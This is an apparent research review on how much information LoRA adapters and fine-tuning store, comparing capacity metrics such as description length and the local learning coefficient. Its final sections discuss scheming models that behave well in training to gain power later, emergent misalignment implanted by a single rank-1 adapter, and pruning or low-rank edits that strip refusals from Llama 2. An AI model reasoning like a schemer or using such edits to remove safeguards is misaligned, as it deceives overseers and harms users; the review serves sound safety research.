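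Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, also used random data but found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and had to learn one random label for each four-token input. Training also included strong weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each step, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Both tend to work against memorization, though Song and Ye didn't test how much each feature of the set-up contributed to the low figure. Capacity still rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of parameters. So capacity seems to be proportional to parameter count across these experiments, but the number of bits per parameter has to be measured for each set-up.

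### What a LoRA adapter can hold

A LoRA adapter can change the output only through a frozen network, so its capacity could differ from that of a model whose parameters are all trained. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng applied the random-token method to adapters. Most of their measurements used a frozen 2.2-million-parameter model that they had pre-trained on Wikipedia text.

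| What training adjusts | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
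| LoRA, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Prompt tuning trains a sequence of vectors placed before the input, 190 in this case, without changing the network's weights. It stored about a sixteenth as much information as LoRA adapters of similar size.

Short training runs underestimate capacity. The LoRA and full-model figures at 16,000 steps are 14 to 34 percent below those at 256,000, and the last doubling of training still raised the figures by 2 to 7 percent. The adapters also start at a disadvantage, because the frozen model's predictions are fitted to Wikipedia text. Before training, encoding a random sequence with those predictions takes 1,165 bits rather than 704. An adapter has to remove this 461-bit excess before any of the sequence counts as stored.

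Three of the adapters had nearly the same number of parameters, but the one on the feed-forward matrices stored 1.5 times as much as the one on the attention matrices. The gap was wider in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. Tan, Du and Feng suggest this is because a feed-forward adapter changes the model's internal state at a position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. The attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, and the one in Qwen stored nothing at a higher rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

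Storage per parameter also rises with rank, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. Total storage grows roughly as r^1.13, a little faster than the number of parameters. The theory in Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, predicts growth in simple proportion to rank. They analyze an adapter BA on one matrix near the end of a language model, which has to memorize a single sequence of tokens. If the matrix has N outputs and the vocabulary has M tokens, and M is much larger than N, the longest sequence the adapter can store has about

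N · r / (2 ln(M/N))

tokens. B has N · r parameters, so each stored token takes 2 ln(M/N) of them, however long the sequence is. With 800 outputs and the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, that comes to about 10. The theory covers only one adapted matrix, so it may miss ways in which adapters in different layers help one another, which could be one reason for the slightly faster growth in the experiments.

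Results for larger models were less conclusive. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.2 and 2.0 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, and the smaller model's adapter reached 2.5 with longer training. Adapters on three models from Pythia, another open family, stored only 0.7 to 1.3. Some runs on very large datasets measured zero bits because the adapter had learned that the tokens were random but hadn't brought any sequence below 704 bits, and the method counts nothing above that threshold.

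### How one number raised the capacity more than fourfold

A frozen network could limit an adapter because it lacks features that only pre-training provides, or for some simpler reason. Tan, Du and Feng attached the same rank-16 adapter to three frozen models of identical design: one pre-trained on Wikipedia, one pre-trained on artificial sequences with simple statistics, and one with random weights. They then repeated the experiment with one extra trainable number that multiplied all the model's scores for possible next tokens.

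| Frozen model | Bits per parameter | With one trainable number on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on Wikipedia | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| Pre-trained on artificial sequences | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| Random weights | 0.71 | 3.23 |

The first column of results would suggest that an adapter needs a pre-trained network to store much. But the random network's problem was the scale of its output. Its weights were so small that no token could score above about 3.8 while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the best it could do for the correct token was

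e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2 percent.

A token with that probability takes about 5.5 bits to encode, so the adapter could save at most half of the 11 bits. The pre-trained networks had learned larger scales, with top scores of about 18 and 27.

But the 2 percent limit doesn't explain the whole drop. Saving half the bits in the adapter's 2,048 training sequences would still have come to about 3.6 bits per parameter, five times what the adapter achieved. The small scale probably also hurt because, when all the scores are small, putting the correct token slightly ahead of the others barely raises its probability. Scaling up the scores turns the same small lead into a confident prediction.

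With the extra number in place, pre-training gave no advantage for random sequences. In a further comparison of five adapters, the attention adapter stored 31 percent more on the random network than on the Wikipedia one, and the other four stored 2 to 7 percent more. Pre-training can still help with storing ordinary text. Stepanyants and colleagues find that the frozen model's predictions make recall of a natural sequence more robust, and that the adapter has to represent a token more strongly when the frozen model assigns it a lower probability. Using random tokens removes this help by design, because the frozen model can't predict them.

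The extra parameter in this experiment can hold at most 32 bits itself, but adding it raised what the adapter stored by about half a million bits. Capacity therefore depends on the whole arrangement of trainable and frozen parts, not just the number of parameters, and the average per parameter doesn't predict what one more parameter will add. For a standard LoRA adapter on a well-trained model, 2 to 3 bits per parameter is a reasonable first estimate if the adapter covers the feed-forward layers. Nobody has measured the bits per parameter for an unusual adapter such as TinyLoRA, which shares a few numbers across many matrices.

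### Capacity available and capacity used

An adapter that could hold six million bits need not learn anything like that much. Thinking Machines used this difference to explain why small adapters do well in reinforcement learning. In the methods they consider, each update is the product of two parts:

- a direction in weight space that would make the sampled answer more likely
- the advantage, a single number for how much better the answer's reward was than the average

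The update's direction depends on the model and the answer but not on how the task assigns rewards. The update therefore carries information about the rewards only through the advantage, and that information is at most the advantage's entropy. For a yes-or-no reward, this limit is about one bit per episode (one sampled answer). It is lower when the outcome is predictable, falling to about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 90 percent of the time and to zero if it always fails.

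Their mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits. At 2 bits each, the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as much. Even the 5.3 million episodes that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero would supply at most 5.3 million bits. Supervised training supplies far more. Language-model data typically has a loss of around 1 bit per token, so 10,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 10 million bits. That is also an upper limit, because it includes details the model need not keep, which excess description length is meant to remove.

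The bound covers only information about the rewards. The weights also pick up information about which answers the model happened to sample. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, who trained the 13-parameter adapter, regard this information as noise. They argue that it tends to cancel out because the model writes new answers in every pass, while the effects of whatever earns rewards accumulate. Thinking Machines note that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information from each episode, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe.

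The argument would explain why rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in experiments that used the best learning rate for each rank. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved almost identically throughout training.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, got the opposite result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and reported average scores of 40.5 percent before training, 40.5 with rank 1, 42.5 with rank 32 and 44.9 with full fine-tuning. They conclude that drastically reducing the number of parameters creates an information bottleneck.

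A shortage of storage is an unlikely explanation, though. The run had at most about a million episodes, and so supplied at most about a million bits, while a rank-1 adapter on a Qwen model of that size stored about 2.3 million in Tan, Du and Feng's measurements. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for every method and otherwise tried only lower ones, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. The differences are also small and somewhat uncertain, because the six test scores behind each reported average actually average 36.6 percent both before training and with rank 32, 34.5 with rank 1, and 38.8 with full fine-tuning.

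A model may also leave capacity unused because it finds a general rule first. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some models that could have memorized the whole training set learned the rule without memorizing first. This happened when learning the rule took less time than memorizing the same amount of random data. Memorizing took much longer when the data would fill more of the model's capacity. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half.

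### The same adapter trained in two ways

Tan, Du and Feng also measured how much an adapter stores about its training examples while learning an ordinary task. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by GRPO. Both methods used three passes over the same 2,000 three-digit additions. Before training, the model solved 77 percent of such problems. Both methods raised this to about the same level, 93.5 to 96 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 94 percent for GRPO.

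Learning to add shortens the codelength of every correct answer, including answers to new problems. To isolate what the adapter had stored about particular examples, they measured how many bits it saved on its 2,000 training answers and subtracted how many it saved on 2,000 new ones. They also trained control adapters on other addition problems, in case one set was easier than the other.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
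|---|---|---|
| Extra bits saved on the training answers | 215 | 113 |
| The same figure for the control adapters | 22 | 55 |
| Bits specific to the training examples | about 193 | about 57 |

Supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much about its examples, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the supervised controls varied by 36 bits between runs. Both amounts are tiny compared with the adapter's capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 4.4 million bits, more than 20,000 times what supervised fine-tuning stored. The stored amounts exclude the skill of addition itself, which helps equally on new problems.

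The difference was much larger for information that the model couldn't guess. In a second task, the model had to read a detail from a personnel record in the prompt. Tan, Du and Feng added questions about secret codes to the training set. The codes appeared only in the training answers, so the model had to memorize them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60 percent of the bits of eight-digit ones. An eight-digit secret carries about 26.4 bits. The adapter stored 4.5 of them if the secret appeared once in the training set, 18.9 if it appeared 4 times and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times. GRPO stored no bits of any secret, although both methods reached 100 percent on the reading task.

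GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes, and the model almost never wrote the secrets. For a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times, it sampled 1,536 answers over the three passes, and at most 10 were correct. It never produced a correct eight-digit secret, so it never received a reward for one. More correct guesses made a two-digit secret slightly more likely, but the average codelength fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, which is still above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess.

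The limit of one bit per episode therefore doesn't rule out storing training answers through reinforcement learning. In the addition task, the model already wrote most of the correct answers, and each reward reinforced a complete answer. The reward design also matters. Tan, Du and Feng gave no credit for partly correct answers, but a reward for each correct digit might have led the model to the secrets step by step.

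## Which metric tracks the capacity a behavior uses up?

A behavior usually takes up only part of what an adapter or a network could hold. How large that part is depends on what "capacity used" means, and there are at least three possibilities:

- storage, the bits about particular training examples that the weights now hold
- learning, the bits absorbed from training that also help on new examples, which excess description length (EDL) estimates
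- room, the bits of other material that the network can no longer hold because it has the behavior

The number of bits stored and the EDL can differ greatly for the same training run. An adapter that memorizes 100,000 random yes-or-no labels stores 100,000 bits, but its EDL should be near zero because nothing it learned helps on new examples. Donoway and colleagues treat a large negative EDL per example as a sign that the model has absorbed information specific to its training set. Conversely, in the addition experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 77 to 94 percent while storing only about 57 bits specific to the training examples.

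The capacity a behavior uses up can differ from the amount of information in the data that taught it. If only one in 1,024 weight settings gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question, learning that one-bit answer uses ten bits of capacity. Learning can also free capacity, since a network that has memorized thousands of sums no longer needs to store them once it can add.

### Three tests for the four metrics

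A metric of the capacity a behavior uses should pass at least three tests. Rewriting the base and fine-tuned models without changing what they compute should not affect it. It should rise with the number of bits the weight change is known to store. And it should be the same for weight changes that store the same number of bits.

Random sequences are useful for the second and third tests because the stored bits are known. Tan, Du and Feng trained rank-1 adapters with 550,000 parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The adapters stored about 0.55 million bits when trained on 800 random sequences, 1.05 million on 1,600 and 1.2 million on 3,200. The stored information more than doubled while the rank and trained parameter count stayed the same.

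Their three adapters of about 37,000 parameters on a smaller model show the reverse problem, since the one with the highest rank stored the least. Adding up the ranks within a layer doesn't fix this, because the totals are 16 for the attention adapter, 12 for the one on all matrices and 10 for the feed-forward one, the reverse of their order by stored bits.

Here is how the four metrics do on the three tests:

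| Metric | Same after rewriting? | Rises with stored bits? | Equal for equal storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed-parameter count | No. A rotation can turn one changed entry into a million. | Not reliably. A merged adapter can change nearly every entry however little it stores. | No. The number format alone can change the count a thousandfold. |
| Rank | Exact rank is the same, but stable rank can change. | No. It can stay at the adapter's limit while the stored bits double. | No. Adapters of rank 3 and 5 stored nearly equal amounts. |
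| Intrinsic dimension | Mostly, but rescaling layers can change it. | Roughly. Memorizing shuffled labels took about 250 times as many dimensions as learning real ones. | No. It depends on which weights the trainable numbers adjust, and on the optimizer. |
| Description length | The shortest description changes by at most the bits needed to specify the rewriting. A compressed file can change far more. | Yes, as a lower limit on the description. | No for the realized change, which can include irrelevant noise. The shortest sufficient edit does better, but no general procedure can find it. |

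Description length is the best measure of the capacity used, because it is the only one of the four metrics for which the amount stored sets a strict lower bound. Suppose a sender transmits an edit and then uses the edited model to compress the random training data. The whole message can't be much shorter than the data, so the edit must take at least about as many bits as it saves on the data. A short edit therefore cannot store much, though an edit that takes a billion bits may also store hardly anything about its training data.

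Intrinsic dimension is less closely related to storage. The 50,000 shuffled digit labels in Li and colleagues' experiment carry about 166,000 bits, and the network needed 190,000 trainable numbers to learn them to the required accuracy. That is close to one bit per number, but adapters have stored two or three, so intrinsic dimension can't be converted to bits at a fixed rate.

### The local learning coefficient

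None of the four metrics directly measures the capacity a behavior uses up. One way to define that capacity is by how much the behavior reduces the number of possible weight settings. Suppose a network has 2^100 distinguishable settings and one in 2^10 shows the behavior. Requiring the behavior leaves 2^90 settings, so the network can store at most 90 bits of anything else, 10 fewer than without the requirement. Real weights are nearly continuous, so the definition has to use volume in weight space instead of a count of settings.

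The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss decreases. In the following three examples, there are two weights, w1 and w2, and a setting of them counts as good if its loss is at most ε.

| Loss | Volume after cutting ε to a quarter | LLC | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | One quarter | 1 | 2 |
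| w1² | One half | 1/2 | 1 |
| w1⁴ | About 71% | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the first example both weights matter, and the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. In the second, w2 has no effect, so the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. In the third, the loss is so flat near zero that w1 needs even less precision. In general, the volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

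where λ is the LLC, and c and m also depend on the shape of the loss. Twice λ gives an effective number of parameters. As *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) explains, the LLC is lower when there are more ways to vary the weights without changing the loss.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the LLC to description length. In their code, describing a model takes log(total volume/volume of weights that do about as well) bits, so a model whose weights need little precision has a short description. More data justifies a tighter tolerance, roughly in proportion to 1/n for n examples. They prove that a two-part code exists whose length, beyond what the true distribution would need, grows as λ log n to leading order. With λ = 100, going from a thousand examples to a million would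 add about 1,000 bits.

The LLC is therefore a rate of growth, not a number of bits. The losses w1² and 100w1² have the same LLC, but at every tolerance the second has a tenth of the volume of good settings, so specifying one takes 3.3 more bits.

### A test on the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether models with a higher estimated LLC are harder to compress. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Over a range of checkpoints for each model, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² values of 0.98 or more.

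These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the fits leave out some checkpoints and both quantities mostly rise during training. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, so the fits cannot show that the LLC explains compressibility better than training length does. A stronger test would compare models at the same training step that had memorized different, known amounts.

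Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. With low-rank approximations of the weight matrices, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the relation flattened late in the largest model's training. Removing attention heads gave such irregular curves that they were not compared with the LLC.

The estimates themselves are also hard to interpret. They come from a random walk around the trained weights that favors low loss and stays near the start:

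estimated λ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the trained weights).

nβ sets how strongly the walk favors low loss. The estimates were in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list as unrealistic. With their setting of nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the loss during the walk averaged 3.3 nats per token above that of the trained model (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the walk was well outside any region of nearly equally good weights. The estimates may still rank the checkpoints of one model correctly, but they shouldn't be read as parameter counts.

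### Has anyone applied it to fine-tuning?

Urdshals and colleagues measured whole networks, and they say their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Subtracting the LLC before fine-tuning from the LLC afterwards would not be straightforward either, because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss and a base model is usually not at a minimum for the new task.

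*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) comes closer. It analyzes the learning coefficient of a LoRA adapter, using a linear approximation of the network around its pre-trained weights. In this approximation, a change to a matrix matters only if the inputs to that matrix activate the change and the model's output is sensitive to the result. The frozen network therefore helps determine how many of the adapter's parameters count.

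They tested this on RoBERTa-base with 512 sentence pairs to rate for similarity, adapting one attention matrix at a time at rank 8. Each adapter had 12,288 trainable parameters, of which 12,224 were independent. If all of those mattered, the coefficient would be half that number, 6,112. All the estimates were below 256, equivalent to fewer than 512 effective parameters, and they varied strongly between layers even though every adapter had the same rank and size.

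Part of this gap comes from the small dataset, because 512 examples can constrain at most 512 directions in the linear approximation. The approximation also gets worse during training. In a smaller experiment with rotated digits, its error eventually became about as large as the change in the model's output. Ferry and colleagues therefore present the approximation as a description of adaptation near the pre-trained weights. It shows that rank and parameter count can be poor guides to an adapter's complexity, but it does not measure how much capacity a behavior took up.

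### How unlikely is a trained network?

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume itself rather than how fast it shrinks. They estimate the probability that randomly chosen weights would produce a network that behaves almost like the trained one. The negative logarithm of that probability measures the network's information content.

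The method moves away from the trained weights in random directions and finds how far it can go in each before the outputs change too much. It then combines these distances into a volume estimate. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few long directions account for most of the volume and random sampling nearly always misses them, so the method also favors directions that seem flat. Even so, the estimates tend to be too small, and their accuracy is unknown.

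For Pythia 31M, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That comes to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. But writing out every weight as a 32-bit number would take only about a billion bits, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much the network stores.

Underestimating the volume is one possible reason, and the choice of prior (the distribution from which one imagines drawing the weights) is another. Scherlis and Belrose use the distribution from which the weights were initialized. If this is Gaussian, a weight that has moved ten standard deviations from the center adds about 72 bits, regardless of its effect on the behavior. With a uniform prior, doubling the allowed range adds one bit per weight, or 31 million bits here, even though the network is the same. Leaving out the prior doesn't work, because some volumes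 would then be infinite. For example, some pixels are blank in every test image of a digit, so the weights applied to them could take any value.

The volume estimates also disagree with the LLC estimates. As the tolerance tightened, the volume around Pythia 31M shrank about as fast as it would if every weight mattered, which would mean an LLC of about 15 million. Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs in the hundreds for the Pythia family. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that they may not see the lower values usual for the LLC because they used KL divergence instead of training loss, or because of their Gaussian prior.

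Comparisons between similar networks look more promising. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of "poison" images. This classifier had a smaller volume, and so a higher information content, than a normally trained one. They could detect the difference from ordinary test images, without the poison set. This suggests that volume responds to the extra complexity of a network that generalizes badly. But the number of extra bits was not known in advance, so we cannot check whether the measured effect is the right size.

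For a fine-tuned behavior, a natural prior would be random changes centered on the base model. If one random change in 5,000 produced the behavior, the behavior would take up about 12 bits by this measure. Gan and Isola's experiments with random edits come close to sampling from this prior. The result would still depend on the size of the random changes, and the test would have to measure only the behavior of interest. Scherlis and Belrose similarly propose measuring volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems.

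### Filling the network and counting what it loses

Displacement is the most direct test of how much capacity a behavior uses. The experimenter trains a network on known facts until it can store no more, then trains it to show the behavior and counts the facts it has lost. If each fact carries a known number of bits, the number of lost facts gives an estimate of the capacity the behavior uses.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) did a related experiment in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, without filling the network first. They sorted 21,036 questions by whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always, sometimes or never answered them correctly. They used rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices to teach the model between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. The model learned nearly all of them, even in the largest set.

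They also measured how many facts moved to a worse category, for example from always correct to sometimes correct:

| New facts | Facts that got worse | Facts that got better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 14.8% | 6.0% |

If the damage came from a lack of capacity, fifty new facts should have done more harm than ten, and a single fact should have done almost none. These adapters have about 1.8 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter they could hold about 3.5 million bits. Even at a generous 50 bits per fact, 3,000 facts would fill only about 4 percent of that.

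Forgetting can overstate the capacity used because new training can interfere with old answers even when the model has spare capacity. Pletenev and colleagues found that when the training data favored certain entities, the model tended to fall back on a few overrepresented answers. The old facts were still in the frozen base weights, so removing the adapter would have restored the old answers. Shuttleworth and colleagues' result with intruder dimensions also supports this, since weakening one direction in each matrix undid a third of the forgetting and barely reduced performance on the new task.

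Adding known facts to the training data sometimes reduced the damage. With ten new facts, adding ten known ones for each new one lowered the share of facts that got worse from 24.5 to 15.8 percent. That improvement is hard to explain if the adapter had run out of capacity, because it now had more examples to fit. But with only one new fact, adding ten known ones raised the share from 5.3 to 11.8 percent.

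A better displacement test would train on the facts and the behavior together:

1. Find the largest number of random bits that the network or adapter can store by itself.
2. Start again from the same weights and mix in the behavior's training data, continuing until the behavior reaches a set score.
3. Find the largest number of random bits that it can store now, and subtract this from the first figure.

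Because the facts stay in the training data, the network can relearn any that the behavior disturbs. As a check, the experimenter could repeat the test with the network only half full, when any loss of facts must come from interference or insufficient training. The experimenter could also replace the behavior with extra random facts of known size to see whether the method recovers the right number of bits.

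Without many repeated runs, the test would still miss a behavior that takes up a few hundred bits. In Tan, Du and Feng's experiments, the standard deviation of capacity across random seeds was about 770 bits for the rank-5 feed-forward adapter and about 24,000 bits for the rank-16 adapter.

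## Does a small footprint show that a hidden disposition is cheap?

If a hidden disposition takes up only a few hundred bits, its small size might matter for safety, because training may do little to remove something that uses so little of the model's capacity.

### The capacity argument

The disposition here is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to gain power later. Parameters that support scheming can't be used for other tasks, so a model without the disposition should be able to earn slightly more reward, and training should tend to remove it. But if scheming takes up almost no capacity, the pressure to remove it is weak.

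In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls an algorithm parameter-simple if a network needs few parameters to encode it. He argues that such algorithms plausibly earn more reward because they leave more parameters for other uses. This could favor scheming, because many different goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, and training could settle on the simplest of them. A model that wants exactly what its developers specified needs that particular goal, even if it takes more parameters to encode. But a schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to defect, which may take extra parameters.

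Carlsmith's rough estimates suggest that the parameters saved by having a simpler goal hardly matter. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1 percent of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer would still need those concepts to understand its training, so a simpler goal saves only the parameters needed to point to a more complex one. Picking one of 2^50 concepts takes 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one bit each, which is one twenty-billionth of the model.

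Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning uses a larger share of the network's resources than the simpler goal frees. In a network that can take 10,000 steps in sequence, ten steps of deciding to behave well use 0.1 percent of the computation. Even if the simpler goal needs a million fewer parameters, that is only 0.0001 percent of the model.

None of the four metrics measures computation. A tiny edit to the weights could make a model do a lot of extra reasoning on every input, and training could select against that reasoning no matter how few weights cause it. The capacity argument also depends on capacity being scarce, but adapters often use only a small part of theirs.

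### Broad misbehavior from one small adapter

The closest measurements are of dispositions that researchers implanted on purpose. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may answer unrelated questions by arguing that AI should enslave humans. Researchers usually test for this by asking the model eight open-ended questions many times. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

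*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. The adapter changed one feed-forward matrix, in layer 24 of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the training data consisted of harmful advice on one subject. Larger edits to the same model give a comparison:

| What training adjusted | Subject of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
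| One rank-1 adapter | Extreme sports | 9.5% |
| One rank-1 adapter | Medicine | 16% |
| One rank-1 adapter | Finance | 21.5% |
| Nine rank-1 adapters | Medicine | 11.25% |
| Adapters on all 336 matrices | Medicine | 18.8% |
| Adapters on all 336 matrices | Extreme sports | 20.2% |
| All the weights | Best result | 36% |

The matrix has 13,824 inputs and 5,120 outputs, so the single adapter has 18,944 trainable parameters, or about 300,000 bits at 16 bits each. On medical advice, one adapter produced a higher rate of misalignment than nine, so the rate doesn't simply follow the size of the edit. The single adapter's higher learning rate and larger scaling factor may explain this.

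Some of the same researchers looked for the mechanism in the nine-adapter model. For each layer, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's average internal state during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Removing each layer's own direction from the internal state lowered misalignment from 11.25 percent to zero, and removing the same direction at every layer lowered it to 1 percent. Removing a direction taken from this model also cut misalignment in the 336-adapter sports model from 20.2 to 4.5 percent.

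But the misalignment direction doesn't fully describe the edit. The output direction of a single rank-1 adapter had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output cut misalignment by 30 percent, while removing that direction from the whole internal state at that layer cut misalignment by 76 percent. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how the rest of the network responds to the adapter.

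A separate replication on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct reached a similar conclusion. The researchers trained adapters of rank 4 and 32 on insecure code, one layer at a time. Training produced strong misalignment at two of the four layers they tried, moderate misalignment at a third and almost none at the fourth. They then averaged the changes the adapters made to the model's internal states and added the result to the original model as a steering vector. This produced similar misbehavior, but only after they multiplied the vector by 20 to 150, and the answers were less coherent than the adapter's at the same level of misalignment.

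In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect from the rank-1 experiment with financial advice, but found that it depended on superficial features of the data. After only 40 examples of safe advice, the misaligned model seemed to recover and stayed aligned through further training on harmful advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sharp turn in the adapter's direction. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase of training but not in later ones, so it isn't a reliable sign that the disposition has formed.

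### The general solution and the narrow one

Training on bad medical advice could in principle produce a model that misbehaves only on medical questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn this narrow solution, but that the general one, in which the model also misbehaves on other topics, is more stable and more efficient.

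*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update from the same project, describes how the team got the narrow solution. They penalized any change in the model's output probabilities on non-medical questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Diluting the bad advice with good advice on other subjects wasn't enough. At a ratio of 1 to 12, general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

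By efficiency they mean reaching a low loss with a small parameter norm. They scaled each trained adapter up and down and measured its loss on the training data at each size. The general solutions reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller norm. To test stability, they replaced the adapter's weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution also turned back into the general one.

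Three of the four metrics could easily fail to show the difference in efficiency. A narrow and a general adapter of the same kind have the same number of trainable parameters and the same maximum rank, and merging either one changes about the same number of weights. The fourth metric, the norm, measures how far the weights moved, but rescaling the layers can change it.

Stability is closer to description length. If one solution tolerates twice as much noise as another for the same rise in loss, each of its numbers can be stored with about one bit less precision. For an adapter with 18,944 numbers, that would shorten the description by about 19,000 bits. This only illustrates the connection, because the researchers did not convert their results into bits.

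The reason the general solution has a lower loss is still unclear. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and that a few failures add a lot to the loss because the model then gives the harmful answer a very low probability. A commenter objected that models recognize medical questions easily. Another said that, in their experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password.

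If making a behavior conditional adds much to its footprint, the small footprint of emergent misalignment may not carry over to scheming. The general solution has a small footprint partly because it has no condition, whereas a schemer behaves well or badly depending on whether it can get away with defecting. But a schemer might not need to learn a separate rule for this, because it could work out from its goal when to behave well.

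### Where safety behavior sits in the weights

Researchers have also tried to locate dispositions that developers train into models deliberately. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the weights behind refusals of harmful requests in Llama 2 chat models. For each weight w, they calculated

|w · ∂L/∂w|,

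which estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight were zero. They then selected weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Setting fewer than 3 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights to zero made it comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent before.

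They also searched by rank, looking for directions in each layer's output that mattered for refusals and were perpendicular to those that mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5 percent, broke the refusals. In one version, the model complied with 71 percent of plain harmful requests and still had an average accuracy of 58 percent.

The two percentages are similar, but the edits are very different because removing a few directions usually changes nearly every entry of a matrix. Both figures measure how much one can remove to break the behavior, so neither is the footprint of safety training, which is how much training changed to create that behavior.

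Locating the weights behind the behavior did not help much to protect it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusals. With 67 percent of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 50 examples still raised the success rate of harmful requests to 85 percent, compared with 91 percent with none frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

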